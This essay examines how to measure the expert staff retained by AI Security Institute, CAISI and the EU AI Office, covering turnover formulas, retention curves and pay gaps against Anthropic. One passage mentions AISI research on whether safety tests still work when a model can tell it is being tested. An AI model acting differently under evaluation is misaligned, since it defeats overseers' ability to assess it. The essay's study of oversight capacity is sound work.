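# Retained technical expertise as a measure of a government's AI capability

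## Why count a government's AI experts?

Retained technical expertise is the technical knowledge and skill of the people who still work for a government, and it is one way to judge how well that government can deal with advanced AI. Since 2023 Britain, the United States and the European Union have each set up a specialist body to test and study the most capable AI models. Observers usually judge these bodies by the models they have tested and the papers and software they have released. Counting the experts, and recording how senior they are, how long they stay and where they go when they leave, helps show whether a body could do the same work again next year.

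### The British, American and European bodies

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It tests leading AI models before and after release, reports its findings to ministers and allied governments, and funds outside research. AISI says it has £66 million a year in funding and more than 100 technical staff, meaning researchers and engineers who do the scientific work, not policy or operations staff. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) traces it back to a Foundation Model Taskforce, which the government announced in April 2023, renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce that September and then turned into the AI Safety Institute. It became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. AISI has no legal power to make a company hand over a model (Cavanaugh and Camilleri,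 *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, 2026), so its testing depends on the companies' goodwill.

The American body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It began in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as CAISI in June 2025, according to NIST. *We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself* (Dinner, 2026) describes NASA's hurry to obey President Trump's order to call AI "super intelligence". CAISI also adopted the term and is now officially CAISSI. It signs voluntary agreements with AI developers, assesses foreign AI systems, and leads unclassified evaluations of national security risks such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards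 for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. It gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

The European AI Office differs from both because it enforces law, specifically the parts of the EU's AI Act that cover general-purpose models, the kind that underlie chatbots. Its powers, according to the European Commission's *European AI Office*, include evaluating models, demanding information from their makers and applying sanctions, and they took full effect in August 2026. The Commission, the EU's executive, created the Office inside one of its own departments and has not renamed it. In the founding text, *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024), the Commission declared a need to "develop expertise and capabilities at Union level", but it planned to fill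 the officials' posts from the department's existing staff. Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* later reported more than 140 employees, including over 40 in the AI safety unit, most of whom had technical backgrounds. The Office was still recruiting as enforcement began, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*.

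### Capacity and output

State capacity is a government's lasting ability to carry out its decisions, as distinct from any single thing it produces. *Foundations for the Future* (Stix, 2021), written before any of the three bodies existed, divides an AI governance institution's capacity into infrastructure and people. AISI's infrastructure would include computing power, testing software and access to unreleased models, which are of little value without people who know how to use them.

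The founders of Britain's AI Security Institute counted technical experts as part of the state's capacity. When Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, arrived as its chair in June 2023, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) had one AI researcher. A year later, in the institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024), Hogarth described the work since then under two headings: "First, we built state capacity…" and "…and now we ship". The first section listed a team of more than 30 technical researchers ahead of the research directors and an advisory board. The second covered the results of tests on publicly available models, a free software package called Inspect for running such tests, and an international scientific report on AI safety.

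Hogarth used the term loosely, because the capacity list also includes the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, a published account of the institute's testing methods and a new website, which most people would call outputs. Still, the order is clear, and other documents from the period support it. In *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, Donelan (2023), the responsible minister, wrote of turning the taskforce into "a more permanent structure". According to Civil Service World's *Government AI taskforce to become an institute*, the taskforce aimed to build the first team inside a G7 government that could evaluate the risks of the most advanced AI.

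Two hypothetical national institutes each have 40 technical staff, and in the same year each tests 16 models and publishes a dozen papers. In December, one loses five senior researchers who had designed its cyberattack tests, negotiated with companies over access and trained the newer staff. In January, a company offers both institutes ten days with an unreleased model that behaves unlike anything before it. The institute that kept its senior researchers has people who have rebuilt a test under that sort of pressure, while the other has last year's tests and staff who know how to run them. A minister could not have seen this difference in the past year's output. How much worse the depleted institute would do is an empirical question. It might do nearly as well if the remaining staff had done most of the work or the leavers had kept good notes.

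Notes can't capture tacit knowledge, though, which is know-how that nobody has written down or could write down. *Our First Year*, by Ilott and Leung, then AISI's director and chief technology officer, describes work that seems likely to depend on it. The institute evaluated 16 models in its first year. Its staff put hundreds of automated questions to a model, had threat experts probe it, and ran trials to see whether AI helped novices or students complete potentially harmful tasks. Building these tests took thousands of hours. No single test was enough, so staff had to combine several kinds of evidence to assess each model, and they had to keep updating the tests as models grew more powerful.

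When an expert resigns, the government keeps the code and the question sets. AISI has made much of that material freely available, and other governments and some AI developers now use Inspect. An expert's judgement about which results to trust, or why a model failed at something it should have managed, is harder to pass on. A set of tests also loses value quickly if none of the remaining staff can rework it.

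Counts of output also rise and fall for reasons unrelated to ability. AISI keeps some results private because they contain sensitive material. In September 2026 the White House reportedly asked frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, to withhold new ones from AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days. During that time AISI's researchers had fewer new models to work on, but they knew as much as before.

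The American case is less clear. In November 2026 ABC News carried an Associated Press report that CAISI had stopped publishing its research, and that Congress had been asking about the missing model reports since August. The halt was either partial or temporary, since NIST lists guidance under the center's newest name, including a draft open for comment until February 2027. People had also left the center, and it had no permanent leader. A reader could not tell from publications alone whether the center had lost the staff who write its reports or was no longer allowed to release them.

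### What experts inside government do

AI companies know far more about their models than officials do, and they benefit when test results look good. The UK set up its AI Safety Institute partly to check their claims. In the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, ministers promised that developers would not be "marking their own homework" on safety.

Legal powers do not remove the need for expertise. The European AI Office can order a company to supply information, but its staff have to notice what is missing from the reply. Piotr Müller, a Polish member of the European Parliament, asked the Commission whether it had the technical capacity to enforce its rules on advanced models. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, answered with the staff numbers that Pisonero Hernández reported and added that the EU's cybersecurity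 agency was helping. That is a reasonable start, but it leaves open how long the 40 people in the safety unit had been there and whether any of them had ever evaluated a frontier model.

Governments also pay outsiders to do much of the technical work, but without experts of their own they have to take the seller's word for its quality. AISI has more than £15 million to give out in research grants and needs people who can tell good proposals from poor ones. Cavanaugh and Camilleri would like it to also help set the requirements for private firms that check AI systems used in critical national infrastructure. CAISI has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the US government, to support the evaluation of AI at the point of purchase. In arrangements like these, a few experts guide a much larger amount of other people's work, and this may be where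 a small team is most useful.

The AI Safety Institute's founders were also concerned about speed. In the foreword to DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the minister called the release of ChatGPT "a Sputnik moment for humanity" and admitted that it had come as a surprise. The institute's mission, according to DSIT's *AI Safety Institute*, was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity".

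AISI's directors described the growing risks of AI in the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), dated 29 November. They stressed their uncertainty but warned that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. Burnham read passages to a committee of MPs the next day and called the institute "a global asset", according to the transcript in Byrne's *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). He also announced a cabinet committee on AI and offered companies AISI's expertise for independent evaluation of their models (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Burnham had also spoken to the leaders of Anthropic and Google DeepMind that weekend, but the letter came from an institute that tests the models itself and doesn't sell any.

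### The case for judging by results

One objection to counting experts is that staffing is only an input, like computing power or office space, and doesn't directly benefit the public. People are safer when a tester finds a dangerous flaw before release and the company fixes it. An institute could keep every senior researcher for ten years without discovering anything useful. A government that made retention its target might also keep people who ought to go, or avoid hiring excellent researchers who would only come for two years. Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue largely from results. They call AISI highly effective because its testing before release has identified dozens of vulnerabilities and because safety nonprofits around the world have adopted its tools. They also note that ten other countries have set up similar organisations.

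This view seems right for judging the past. Results, rather than staffing figures, should determine whether taxpayers got value for last year's £66 million. The view is less convincing about the future, because this year's results depended a good deal on people who may since have left. Cavanaugh and Camilleri themselves count the recruitment of technical talent among AISI's successes, and they call its technical staff "its most critical asset". Hogarth, in turn, did not value capacity for its own sake, and argued that government could only keep pace if it could "ship fast and iterate". Staffing figures are therefore most useful alongside results, as a sign of whether the results are likely to continue.

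### What there is to count

Four indicators can stand in for retained expertise, though none measures it directly. Seniority is how experienced the technical staff are. In an early version of this measure, the AI Safety Institute (AISI, 2024) counted two dozen researchers with over 165 years of combined experience, or roughly seven years each. Tenure is how long current staff have worked for the body. Departures are the people who leave, whom analysts usually count relative to the size of the staff. The pay gap is the difference between what the government pays an expert and what another employer would pay; AISI has been able to pay more than typical civil service posts do, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. None of these indicators tracks experts after they leave, which may be a mistake. In October 2026, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to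 move to White House* (2026) relayed news of a plan to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. CAISI would count three departures, but the federal government would still employ all three. Experts who join a frontier lab or a nonprofit are harder to classify. The state may have lost their knowledge altogether, or they may keep using it for the public purpose at their new employer, which is called diffusion. For instance, a former government tester might build better safety tests at a company, or might spend the next five years on work the government never hears about.

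## How are seniority, tenure and turnover measured?

Every figure on staff retention starts from a count of who works for the body, and official statisticians do not all count the same people. Headcount is the number of staff on a given date, whatever hours they work. Full-time equivalent (FTE) weights each person by hours, so a researcher who works three days a week adds 1 to the headcount and 0.6 to the FTE total. *Whitehall Monitor 2026*, the Institute for Government's yearly review of the British civil service, uses FTE for the size of the workforce but headcount for turnover. That seems sensible, since part-timers who resign take all their knowledge with them, regardless of their hours.

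The British count leaves out contractors, agency workers and people on unpaid leave or career breaks, according to the Cabinet Office's *Quality and Methodology Information for Civil Service Statistics 2026* (2026). The American count includes active employees who are not currently drawing pay, according to the Office of Personnel Management (OPM). An engineer who takes an unpaid year at a university could therefore drop out of the British headcount but stay in the American one. Reorganisations also change headcounts. DSIT grew by 17.7% in the year to the third quarter of 2025, largely because some 930 digital staff, who were already civil servants, transferred from the Cabinet Office, according to the Institute for Government.

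The share of senior staff is the number of senior people divided by the total, so it depends on who counts as senior. Britain had two official counts of its top civil servants in 2025, 7,775 and 6,905, because the larger one includes some health professionals, military personnel and senior diplomats. Below that level, departments set their own grades, and the Cabinet Office maps these onto common levels by pay and job weight. That scale was not designed to measure technical depth, so a gifted cryptographer who manages no one may rank below a competent administrator with a large team. Years of relevant experience would be a better measure for an AI institute, although someone would still have to decide whether five years of training large models counts for more than fifteen years of academic statistics.

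### The separation rate

The separation rate is the number of people who leave in a year divided by the average headcount of that year:

separation rate = leavers ÷ ((headcount at start + headcount at end) ÷ 2)

According to the Cabinet Office's *Civil Service Statistics* (2025), civil service headcount rose from 542,840 in March 2024 to 549,660 in March 2025, and 38,610 people left in between. Dividing the number of leavers by the average headcount of 546,250 gives a turnover rate of 7.1%.

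The choice of denominator hardly matters in an organisation that size, but it matters a great deal in a young institute. If an institute grows from 40 to 80 technical staff in a year while nine people leave, its turnover rate is 15% of average headcount, 22.5% of opening headcount and about 11% of closing headcount, so a press officer or a critic could quote the figure that best supports their case.

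Measured turnover also depends on who counts as a leaver. The official British rate covers only people who leave the civil service altogether. The Institute for Government publishes a wider measure that adds moves between departments, which fell from 12.7% in 2023/24 to 8.9% a year later. Most of the fall came from fewer transfers. The 2023/24 figure was unusually high because a record 5.2% of officials had changed department, according to Civil Service World's *Proportion of officials leaving the civil service falls*. The government had just created DSIT and two other departments, which probably explains the record.

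The same thing may now happen to AISI. In July 2026 the government announced that it would break up DSIT and move the institute to the Cabinet Office, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*. On the wider measure, everyone at AISI could be counted as having left a department without changing jobs. No published figures cover moves within a single department. If a researcher had given up testing models for a policy job elsewhere in DSIT, the institute would have lost a tester, but the official data would not have shown it.

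The official list of reasons for leaving also includes secondment to an organisation outside the civil service, so a researcher on a year's loan to a company can count as a leaver, while one on loan to another department does not.

Reasons for leaving should be recorded separately, because a single turnover rate combines very different kinds of departure. *Civil Service Statistics* (Markson, 2026) reports that 37,945 people left the civil service in 2025-26, of whom 17,085 resigned, 10,895 retired and 3,555 were dismissed. The overall leaving rate was 6.9% and the resignation rate was 3.1%. An AI institute probably has few people near retirement but may have many on fixed-term contracts. It would need to distinguish researchers who resigned from those whose contracts ran out, and perhaps also from those who asked for a renewal and did not get one.

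### Why tenure misleads in a growing body

Average tenure is a poor measure of retention in any organisation that is hiring quickly, because it covers only the time current staff have served so far.

Suppose that every member of staff is equally likely to leave at any moment, at a rate of h per year, and that headcount grows at a steady rate g. To replace its leavers and still grow, the body must recruit at a yearly rate of (g + h) times its current size. Now take the people who joined a years ago. The body was smaller then, by a factor of e^(−ga), so it recruited proportionately fewer of them. Only a fraction e^(−ha) of those recruits are still there. Multiplying the three terms gives the density of today's staff at tenure a:

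(g + h) × e^(−(g + h)a)

This is an exponential distribution with a mean of 1/(g + h). The completed stay, from joining to leaving, has a mean of 1/h, which does not depend on growth.

| Invented body | g | h | Mean tenure (years) | Mean completed stay (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable size | 0 | 0.20 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Doubling every year | 0.69 | 0.20 | 1.1 | 5.0 |
| Doubling every year, staff leave twice as fast | 0.69 | 0.40 | 0.9 | 2.5 |
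| Stable size, staff leave very fast | 0 | 0.89 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Shrinking by about a tenth a year | −0.10 | 0.20 | 10.0 | 5.0 |

A mean tenure of 1.1 years could describe an institute that doubles in size each year and loses 18% of each intake within a year, or one of stable size that loses 59%. Mean tenure also gives little warning when staff start leaving faster. If the exit rate at the growing institute doubles, mean tenure falls only from about 13 months to 11. The shrinking body has the longest mean tenure in the table because it replaces only half of the people who leave, but its staff stay no longer than those in the first two rows.

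Averaging the completed stays of people who left this year fails for the same reason. In this model the leavers are a random draw from current staff, and most current staff in a body that is doubling in size are new, so the leavers' average stay would also be 1.1 years. To get the true figure of five years, an analyst would have to follow everyone who joined in a given period until the last of them left, which could take decades for a body that began in 2023.

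Staff do not leave at a constant rate. Few resign in their first months, and fixed-term contracts tend to end in clusters. The formula is still a fair guide for a large and settled workforce. New Zealand's public service had unplanned turnover (resignations, retirements, dismissals and similar exits among permanent staff) of 10.8% in 2026 and an average length of service of 8.4 years, according to the Public Service Commission's *Career development* (2026). A constant exit rate of 0.108 with no growth would imply an average of 9.3 years. Some growth or some planned departures would account for the difference.

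### Following a group of joiners

A retention curve shows the share of a group of joiners still in post after each month or year. It tracks people from the date they joined, so a wave of recent hiring does not lower it. Most of a young institute's joiners have not left yet, so their total length of stay is unknown. Someone eight months into the job, for example, will stay at least eight months but may stay much longer. Leaving such people out would exclude the staff who have stayed, and treating them as if they had left today would record departures that have not happened.

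The Kaplan-Meier method, which Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published in 1958, handles this by counting each person only for the time they were observed. Medical researchers use it when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial. The table below applies it to ten invented joiners, ordered by length of observation.

| Joiner | Months observed | Status | In post just before this month | Estimated share staying beyond it |
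|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | Left | 10 | 90% |
| B | 8 | Still in post | 9 | 90% |
| C | 12 | Left | 8 | 79% |
| D | 14 | Still in post | 7 | 79% |
| E | 18 | Left | 6 | 66% |
| F | 20 | Still in post | 5 | 66% |
| G | 24 | Left | 4 | 49% |
| H | 26 | Still in post | 3 | 49% |
| I | 30 | Still in post | 2 | 49% |
| J | 36 | Still in post | 1 | 49% |

At six months all ten people are under observation and one leaves, so the estimated share who stay is 0.9. B drops out of the calculation at eight months because B is still employed but joined only eight months ago. When C leaves at twelve months, seven of the eight people still under observation stay, so the estimate becomes 0.9 × 7/8, or 79%. The analyst multiplies this by 5/6 when E leaves and by 3/4 when G leaves. In general, when d of the n people still under observation leave at a given time, the analyst multiplies the estimate by (1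 − d/n).

An estimated 49% of joiners stay beyond two years, which puts the median stay at 24 months. Cruder calculations on the same ten people give different results. Six of the ten are still in post, an apparent retention rate of 60%, but two of those six joined less than 18 months ago and have had little time to leave. The four who left stayed 15 months on average, and the six who remain have a mean tenure of about 22 months.

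The method assumes that B, who joined eight months ago, will face the same risks of leaving at 12 and 24 months that C and G faced, which may not be true in government. If the institute has raised its pay since C and G left, B may well be more likely to stay, and the curve will underestimate retention. It will overestimate retention if companies have started offering twice as much. An analyst with enough joiners can draw a separate curve for each year's intake and compare them.

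### Small numbers

Ten people are too few for that. Only four joiners were still under observation at 24 months, so G's departure alone lowered the estimate by 16 percentage points, and the standard error at that point is about 19 percentage points.

A hundred people are better, though not by as much as one might expect. If 15 out of 100 staff leave in a year, the separation rate is 15%, and as a record of what happened that figure is exact. But a minister who wants to know whether the institute has a retention problem is asking about the underlying tendency to leave, of which one year's departures are a noisy sign. The Wilson interval is a standard way to put limits on a proportion from a small group. With p for the observed proportion, n for the number of people and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it runs from the lower to the upper value of

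(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

If 15 of 100 staff leave in a year, the underlying turnover rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 23%. A rate of 9% would be unremarkable in most offices, but at 23% nearly a quarter of the staff would leave every year. If 22 people left the following year, departures would have risen by almost half, but a change of that size could easily happen by chance.

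Turnover is even harder to estimate for senior staff, because there are fewer of them. If three out of ten leave, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 60%. The uncertainty is probably greater than that, because the formula behind this range treats each departure as independent, and senior researchers often leave together to found a company or follow a colleague. For a group this small, finding out who left and why makes more sense than calculating a rate.

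### How headcount hides the loss of senior people

Suppose a body has 10 senior experts and 90 other technical staff. If each senior expert counts as 3 and everyone else as 1, the stock of expertise is 30 + 90 = 120. If five senior experts leave, headcount falls by 5%, but the weighted stock falls by 15, or 12.5%. If the body then hires five junior researchers, headcount returns to 100 and the staffing return shows no loss, but the weighted stock is 110, still more than 8% below its original level.

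The weight of 3 is illustrative and not based on evidence. With a weight of 10 the five departures would remove 26% of the stock, and with a weight of 1 they would remove 5%, so the result depends heavily on the weight. Salary is the obvious basis for setting it, since the data exist. Median pay in the civil service in 2025 ran from £26,640 in the administrative grades to £92,540 at the top, a ratio of about 3.5. But government pay scales are a doubtful guide to the value of AI researchers, because the government sets those scales itself and may be paying its scarcest people too little. Managers could instead rate their own staff, but they might give higher ratings to the people they would like to keep. An analyst could also measure how much the work suffers after each departure, though by then the weights would be of little use for prediction.

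A weighted total of staff expertise doesn't show how many people can do each important task. If three people understand how a test for dangerous biological knowledge works, losing one does little harm, but when the last one leaves, the body loses the test, whatever that person's grade. A list of important tasks with the number of people who can do each would be more useful to a director, but awkward to publish because it would reveal the body's weak points.

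### How managers can flatter the figures

A body can raise its share of senior staff by promoting people or giving them grander titles. Something like this has happened across the British civil service, for reasons unrelated to AI. Years of pay restraint led departments to promote staff early and to advertise the same jobs at higher grades, which the Institute for Government calls grade inflation. Grades 6 and 7, the two levels below the senior civil service, made up 7% of officials in 2010 and 17% in 2025. Some of that growth came from real changes in the work, such as Brexit policy and the automation of clerical jobs. The trend continued into 2026, when it helped to push up median pay, according to Civil Service World's *Civil Service Statistics* (2026). The companion figure for the senior share is experience at the time of joining, which a new job title cannot change. Pay within each grade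 is also a useful check. Median pay for the civil service as a whole was 0.4% higher in real terms in 2025 than in 2010, although pay in the individual grades had fallen.

The separation rate improves even when managers keep people who should go. In November 2025 a minister told Parliament that DSIT had dismissed two people for failing probation since its creation, according to *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2025), a page on Parallel Parliament, which republishes parliamentary questions. Such a small number for a whole department might reflect careful hiring or a reluctance to dismiss anyone, and the minister's answer doesn't show which. It would help to count separately the leavers whom managers had wanted to keep. The British pay review body for senior officials calls these "regrettable losses". The Institute for Government wants the government to publish aggregated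 performance records for people who leave under voluntary exit schemes.

Those schemes also distort the rate by giving staff who were about to resign a reason to wait for a payout. The Institute for Government suggests this as one possible cause of the fall in resignations in 2024/25, and warns ministers against treating lower turnover as a sign that the problem is solved while exit schemes and hiring freezes are under way. Markson reported that voluntary exits then rose from 615 to 2,690 in 2025/26. A hiring freeze also raises average tenure, for the reason given in the table above, so figures for average tenure should include the number of new joiners.

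The simplest way for an institute to understate its turnover is to use contractors, whom official British statistics exclude. If it puts the people most likely to leave on contracts from the start, it will never have to report their departures. *The Federal Workforce One Year into the Trump Administration* (Partnership for Public Service, 2026) notes the same gap in American federal data. The remedy is to read payroll and non-payroll numbers together. DSIT has published both every month, with payroll staff by grade and other workers by type, and its February 2026 figures came out that March. If the payroll shrinks and the contractor count grows by the same amount, the people who left the payroll may still be working there as contractors.

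Retention curves are harder to manipulate, but a body could still leave out secondees or count tenure only from the end of probation. Publishing the total number of joiners next to the curve would expose both omissions.

### What governments publish

Britain takes a yearly census of its roughly 500,000 civil servants. Every organisation sends the Cabinet Office an anonymous record for each current member of staff and for everyone who left in the previous twelve months. The results appear about 16 weeks after the end of March and include headcount, grade, pay, leavers and reasons for leaving. Individual departments can also publish their own figures. The Ministry of Defence's *MOD biannual civilian personnel report* (2026), issued twice a year, gives figures on civilian staff joining and leaving.

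The Cabinet Office figures do not list AISI separately. Even if they did, privacy rules would remove most of the detail, because the Cabinet Office rounds its figures to the nearest five and withholds any count from 1 to 4. In its own analysis, the Institute for Government replaces each withheld count with a 3, which makes no real difference in a workforce of half a million. But in a table of senior leavers from a body of about a hundred people, most of the cells could be substituted values.

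American data are more detailed and more frequent. The Office of Personnel Management publishes monthly files with a row for each federal employee, each person who joins and each who leaves, without names. The series starts in January 2010, and by early November the *Data Downloads* page had files up to September 2026. Outsiders can filter leavers by occupation and by "subagency", the lowest level of organisation in the data. CAISI is a unit within NIST, so it is probably below that level and impossible to isolate.

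The American files also have a timing problem, because monthly headcounts in the middle of 2025 probably included many people who had already stopped working. According to the Office of Personnel Management's *Workforce Changes*, 141,084 employees accepted a 2025 offer to resign later in the year and take fully paid leave until then.

Members of parliament can ask for figures missing from official statistics, but the answers are patchy. One on Parallel Parliament gives 148 leavers from DSIT since its creation, but no headcount from which to calculate a turnover rate. Another gives 14 researchers in the Frontier AI Taskforce, AISI's forerunner, but does not give the number of leavers. Parallel Parliament's *Incubator for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports that a government team building AI tools had filled 43 of its 70 posts, but does not report departures. Parallel Parliament's *Centre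 for Data Ethics and Innovation and Responsible Technology Adoption Unit* (2025) records an MP's October 2025 question about the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, which had about 33 FTE staff in March 2024. The minister replied that DSIT had disbanded the unit and spread its functions among other teams, but the exchange does not show how many of the 33 stayed in government.

AISI does not appear to publish a separation rate, an average tenure or a retention curve. It reports having "100+ technical staff", which would remain true if thirty people left and thirty others replaced them. CAISI and the European AI Office may not publish a separation rate either, though this is less certain. The figures the Commission gave the European Parliament for the AI Office were headcounts. A single written question to ministers could ask for AISI's technical headcount on two dates a year apart and the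 number of technical staff who left in between, which would be enough to calculate a separation rate. Asking for the month each leaver joined would provide much of the data needed for a retention curve.

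## How large is the pay gap, and does it decide who stays?

AISI does not publish how many technical staff it loses, but it does advertise salaries for new staff. Most offers in 2026 were between £65,000 and £145,000 a year. The salary combines a base on the civil service scale with a technical talent allowance. The allowance is ordinary pay, according to the AI Security Institute's *Careers* page. AISI makes no pension contribution on it, since the 28.97% employer contribution applies only to the base salary.

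The salary bands below come from the AI Security Institute's *Misuse Red Team* advert, which closed on 30 September 2026. The last column applies the 28.97% rate to each base salary.

| Level | Base salary | Technical allowance | Total salary | Employer pension contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 | £65,000–£75,000 | £11,540 |
| 4 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 | £85,000–£95,000 | £13,720 |
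| 5 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 | £105,000–£115,000 | £17,850 |
| 6 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 | £125,000–£135,000 | £21,610 |
| 7 | £74,605 | £70,395 | £145,000 | £21,610 |

On the lowest offer, £65,000, the employer's contribution is about £11,540. It would be about £18,830 if the whole salary counted, so the recruit loses roughly £7,290 a year in contributions. At Level 7 the difference is more than £20,000.

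Most civil servants belong to a scheme called alpha, which promises a yearly pension worth 2.32% of pensionable pay for each year worked, rather than building up these contributions in a personal pot. One year on the lowest offer therefore adds about £925 a year to the pension, compared with about £1,510 if all the pay were pensionable. People who leave within two years normally get only a refund of their own contributions or a transfer, so the pension is a weak incentive for anyone who expects a short stay.

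AISI's salary totals have also stayed the same while civil service pay has risen. An earlier advert, which JobLeads reproduced, offered a Level 7 base of £68,770 and an allowance of £76,230. The AI Security Institute's *Research Engineer/Research Scientist* advert, with a June 2026 deadline, offered a base of £71,525 and an allowance of £73,475. The September advert raised the base again and cut the allowance by the same amount, so the total was £145,000 in all three. A new recruit at that level gained about £1,690 in pension contributions and nothing in take-home pay. Existing staff may have done better, since adverts cover only new offers.

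The AI Security Institute's *Research Director* advert put the usual pay of senior technical staff at £105,000 to £145,000 but offered to consider more for that post. Civil Service World's *Cabinet Office offers up to £163k for AI innovation director* (2026) describes a job coordinating the use of AI across departments. If the whole salary is pensionable, as is usual for senior civil servants, someone at the top of the job's pay range would receive an employer pension contribution of about £47,200, more than twice what AISI contributes at Level 7. AISI is due to move into the Cabinet Office, which may make its senior scientists more aware of this difference.

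### The same work at a frontier lab

Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, recruits in London for work similar to AISI's. Its alignment researchers study how to keep AI systems behaving as people intend, and some try to defeat the company's own safety methods. Built In's copy of the job advert, *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science*, listed a salary range of £260,000 to £370,000. Another copy, Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* (2026), is dated 7 March 2026. The company offers equity, a stake in the company, in addition to salary.

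The closest AISI post is probably on its Model Transparency team, which studies whether safety tests still work when a model can tell it is being tested. AISI expects to hire for that team at Level 4, or at Level 5 for exceptional candidates. Both employers want hands-on AI research experience, but Anthropic warns London applicants that they may not hear back unless they are an unusually strong fit. The people Anthropic hires might therefore join AISI at a higher level, so the comparison needs to cover several levels.

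| AISI level | AISI salary | Anthropic's London salary as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | £85,000–£95,000 | 2.7 to 4.4 |
| 5 | £105,000–£115,000 | 2.3 to 3.5 |
| 6 | £125,000–£135,000 | 1.9 to 3.0 |
| 7 | £145,000 | 1.8 to 2.6 |

Even the bottom of Anthropic's range is almost twice the top of AISI's. Tax narrows the gap a little. At English rates for 2025/26, and before any pension contributions, a salary of £90,000 leaves about £62,800 after income tax and National Insurance, and one of £315,000 leaves about £178,700. The higher salary is 3.5 times the lower before tax and 2.8 times after.

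Location makes little difference to these figures. Anthropic offered £250,000 to £270,000 in an older version of the London advert and $315,000 to $340,000 for similar work in the United States. At $1.30 to the pound, the London range comes to $325,000 to $351,000. AISI therefore cannot count on Anthropic paying less in Britain. The top of Anthropic's London range has since risen by 37%, while the top of AISI's range has not changed.

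AI labs also hire for work other than safety research. Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Science of Scaling* (2026) advertised a London post developing the next generation of models. An AISI researcher who could do that job qualifies for more lab jobs than a colleague whose skills suit only safety testing, although both may earn the same government salary.

Nonprofits compete for the same people. Resolution, an alignment research organisation with a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving, describes its pay as "well above nonprofit and academic norms" but will not match the equity at frontier labs. It publishes no salary range with that description, so it is unclear whether it pays more than AISI, or by how much. A researcher who dislikes the idea of working for an AI company may find such a nonprofit's offer more tempting than a lab's.

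### What the stock market listing changed

Anthropic first sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026, at $83 each. According to Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*, staff already held about 1.8 billion stock options, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price, in this case $2.91 on average. They also held more than 1.1 billion other share awards. At the listing price, the average option was worth about $80.

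*Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee worth* (Fore, 2026) put the total at $232 billion, or about $44 million for each of 5,300 employees. That average is a poor guide to what a typical employee holds. Cameron relayed an outside estimate that up to 2,800 employees had more than $10 million each and that 600 early ones had more than $100 million. On those numbers, the median would be around $10 million, less than a quarter of the mean. Former staff may also own part of the total, which would put the average for current staff below $44 million.

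An AISI researcher who moves to Anthropic now would not get these gains, because new shares are granted at roughly the market price. For a newcomer's shares to repeat the rise from $2.91 to $83, the company would have to grow from its listing value of $1.5 trillion to more than $40 trillion, which is more than the United States produces in a year. The listing did make new awards easier to value and eventually to sell. Before it, candidates had to guess what private shares would eventually be worth, and a cautious person might have counted them at half their stated value or less. A fair comparison of offers today adds the yearly value of the share award to the salary, with some discount for risk.

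The discount should not be trivial. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 and closed the next day at $88.30, a fall of 21%, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026). Fore reported that employees other than the founders could sell only up to 10% of their stock on the first day and another 35% after the company's 2026 results. The remaining restrictions end in steps over the following year. They also cover former employees, so staff don't need to stay to wait them out. Awards that staff have not yet earned are a stronger reason to stay, because people who resign usually forfeit them.

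Anthropic's listing may even lead some experts to move into government. Palazzolo's *Will Anthropic's IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* raises the possibility that newly rich staff will leave. The pay gap may hardly matter to someone with $10 million in shares, who can afford to work for £115,000. But the money could also strengthen AISI's competitors, since Resolution expects the listing to bring a large flow of donations to AI safety nonprofits.

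### Pay rules in Washington and Brussels

US law caps pay at federal agencies. Most federal professionals are on the General Schedule, a scale of 15 grades, and could earn no more than $195,200 in 2025, including the supplement for expensive cities. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, groups the grades into broader bands under the same cap. The salary in Anthropic's American advert started at $315,000, 1.6 times the federal maximum, and most federal researchers earn less than that maximum.

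The ceiling has exceptions. Agencies can request "critical pay" for a post that needs extremely rare expertise, up to a cabinet secretary's salary, which was $250,600 in 2025. Anything higher needs the president's approval. The law allows at most 800 such posts across the government. Managers can also pay a retention incentive, normally up to 25% of basic pay, to someone likely to leave without it. Even a cabinet secretary's salary is well below Anthropic's lowest American figure.

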